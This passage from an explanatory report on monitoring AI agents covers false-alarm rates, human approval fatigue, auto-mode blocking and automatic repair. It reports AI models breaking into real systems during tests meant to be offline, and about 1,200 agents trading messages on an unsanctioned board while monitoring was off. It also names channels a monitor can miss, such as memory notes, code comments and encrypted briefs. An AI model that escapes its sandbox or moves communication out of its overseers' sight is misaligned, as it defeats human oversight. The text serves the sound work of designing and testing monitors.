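A second check can remove many of the false alarms. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, about 17 alarms would remain, 16 of them real. The benefit would be smaller if the two checks shared mistakes, as with two reviewers on the same model. Anthropic's two passes are a more realistic example, since the second removed about 95% of the false alarms but also let more dangerous actions through.

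Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an extreme case of a scan flagging too many transcripts for a person to review. Anthropic was looking for cases where its models had broken into real systems during tests that should have had no internet access. A first scan of about 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million, roughly 2%, for signs of an internet connection. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts and found four incidents, all of which Anthropic already knew about. A person spending one minute on each flagged transcript would have needed about 85 working years to do the same review.

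#### Who handles the alarms

People catch fewer dangerous actions as they review more requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers approved or refused an agent's commands one by one. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused it 13.6% of the time overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length.

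The testers weren't working on their own code, so they may have cared less than a real developer would. Still, Claude Code's users approve 97% of such requests in ordinary use. They are more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude presents. A developer might therefore do better to review once how the orchestrator has divided the whole task, alongside the user's request, than to approve each brief as it goes out.

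Many alarms don't need to reach a person. When Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason, and the agent tries another way. Claude Code turns to the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. A monitor for briefs could similarly return "one counter per client" to the limiter subagent with the user's sentence attached. A false alarm would lead to one unnecessary rewrite.

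Dubey tested automatic repair more directly. After an alarm, the harness returned the agent to the last step where it had gathered facts and let it continue from there. This rescued 45% of the failed runs, compared with 16% for trying again. It raised the overall success rate from 52% to 73% and used about one extra model call per run.

### Channels without a monitor

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, according to an investigation by the AI evaluation organization METR (2026). Anderson notes that OpenAI had deliberately turned off its monitoring for those tests, so no working monitor missed the messages. A monitor covers only the channels it is attached to, and the incident shows how much agents can tell each other outside the channels their developers intended.

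The same limit applies when agents aren't trying to evade monitoring. In the rate-limit task, a monitor on the delegation messages would catch "per client" in the orchestrator's brief. It would miss the phrase if another agent read it in a code comment or a memory note instead. If the provider encrypted the messages, a monitor on the developer's machine couldn't read the brief either.

Reviews after the event can also miss incidents. Anthropic found three of its four incidents in an initial scan of about 141,000 transcripts. It missed the fourth because its search for runs with possible internet access had left out the transcripts that contained it, so a more accurate reviewer would not have caught it either.

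A company can test its monitor's coverage without waiting for a fault by putting a harmless marked sentence into a brief, a report, a peer message, a task-list entry, a source file and a memory note, then checking which of the six appear in the monitor's records. If the memory note is missing, agents can pass on a mistake through memory notes without the monitor seeing it.
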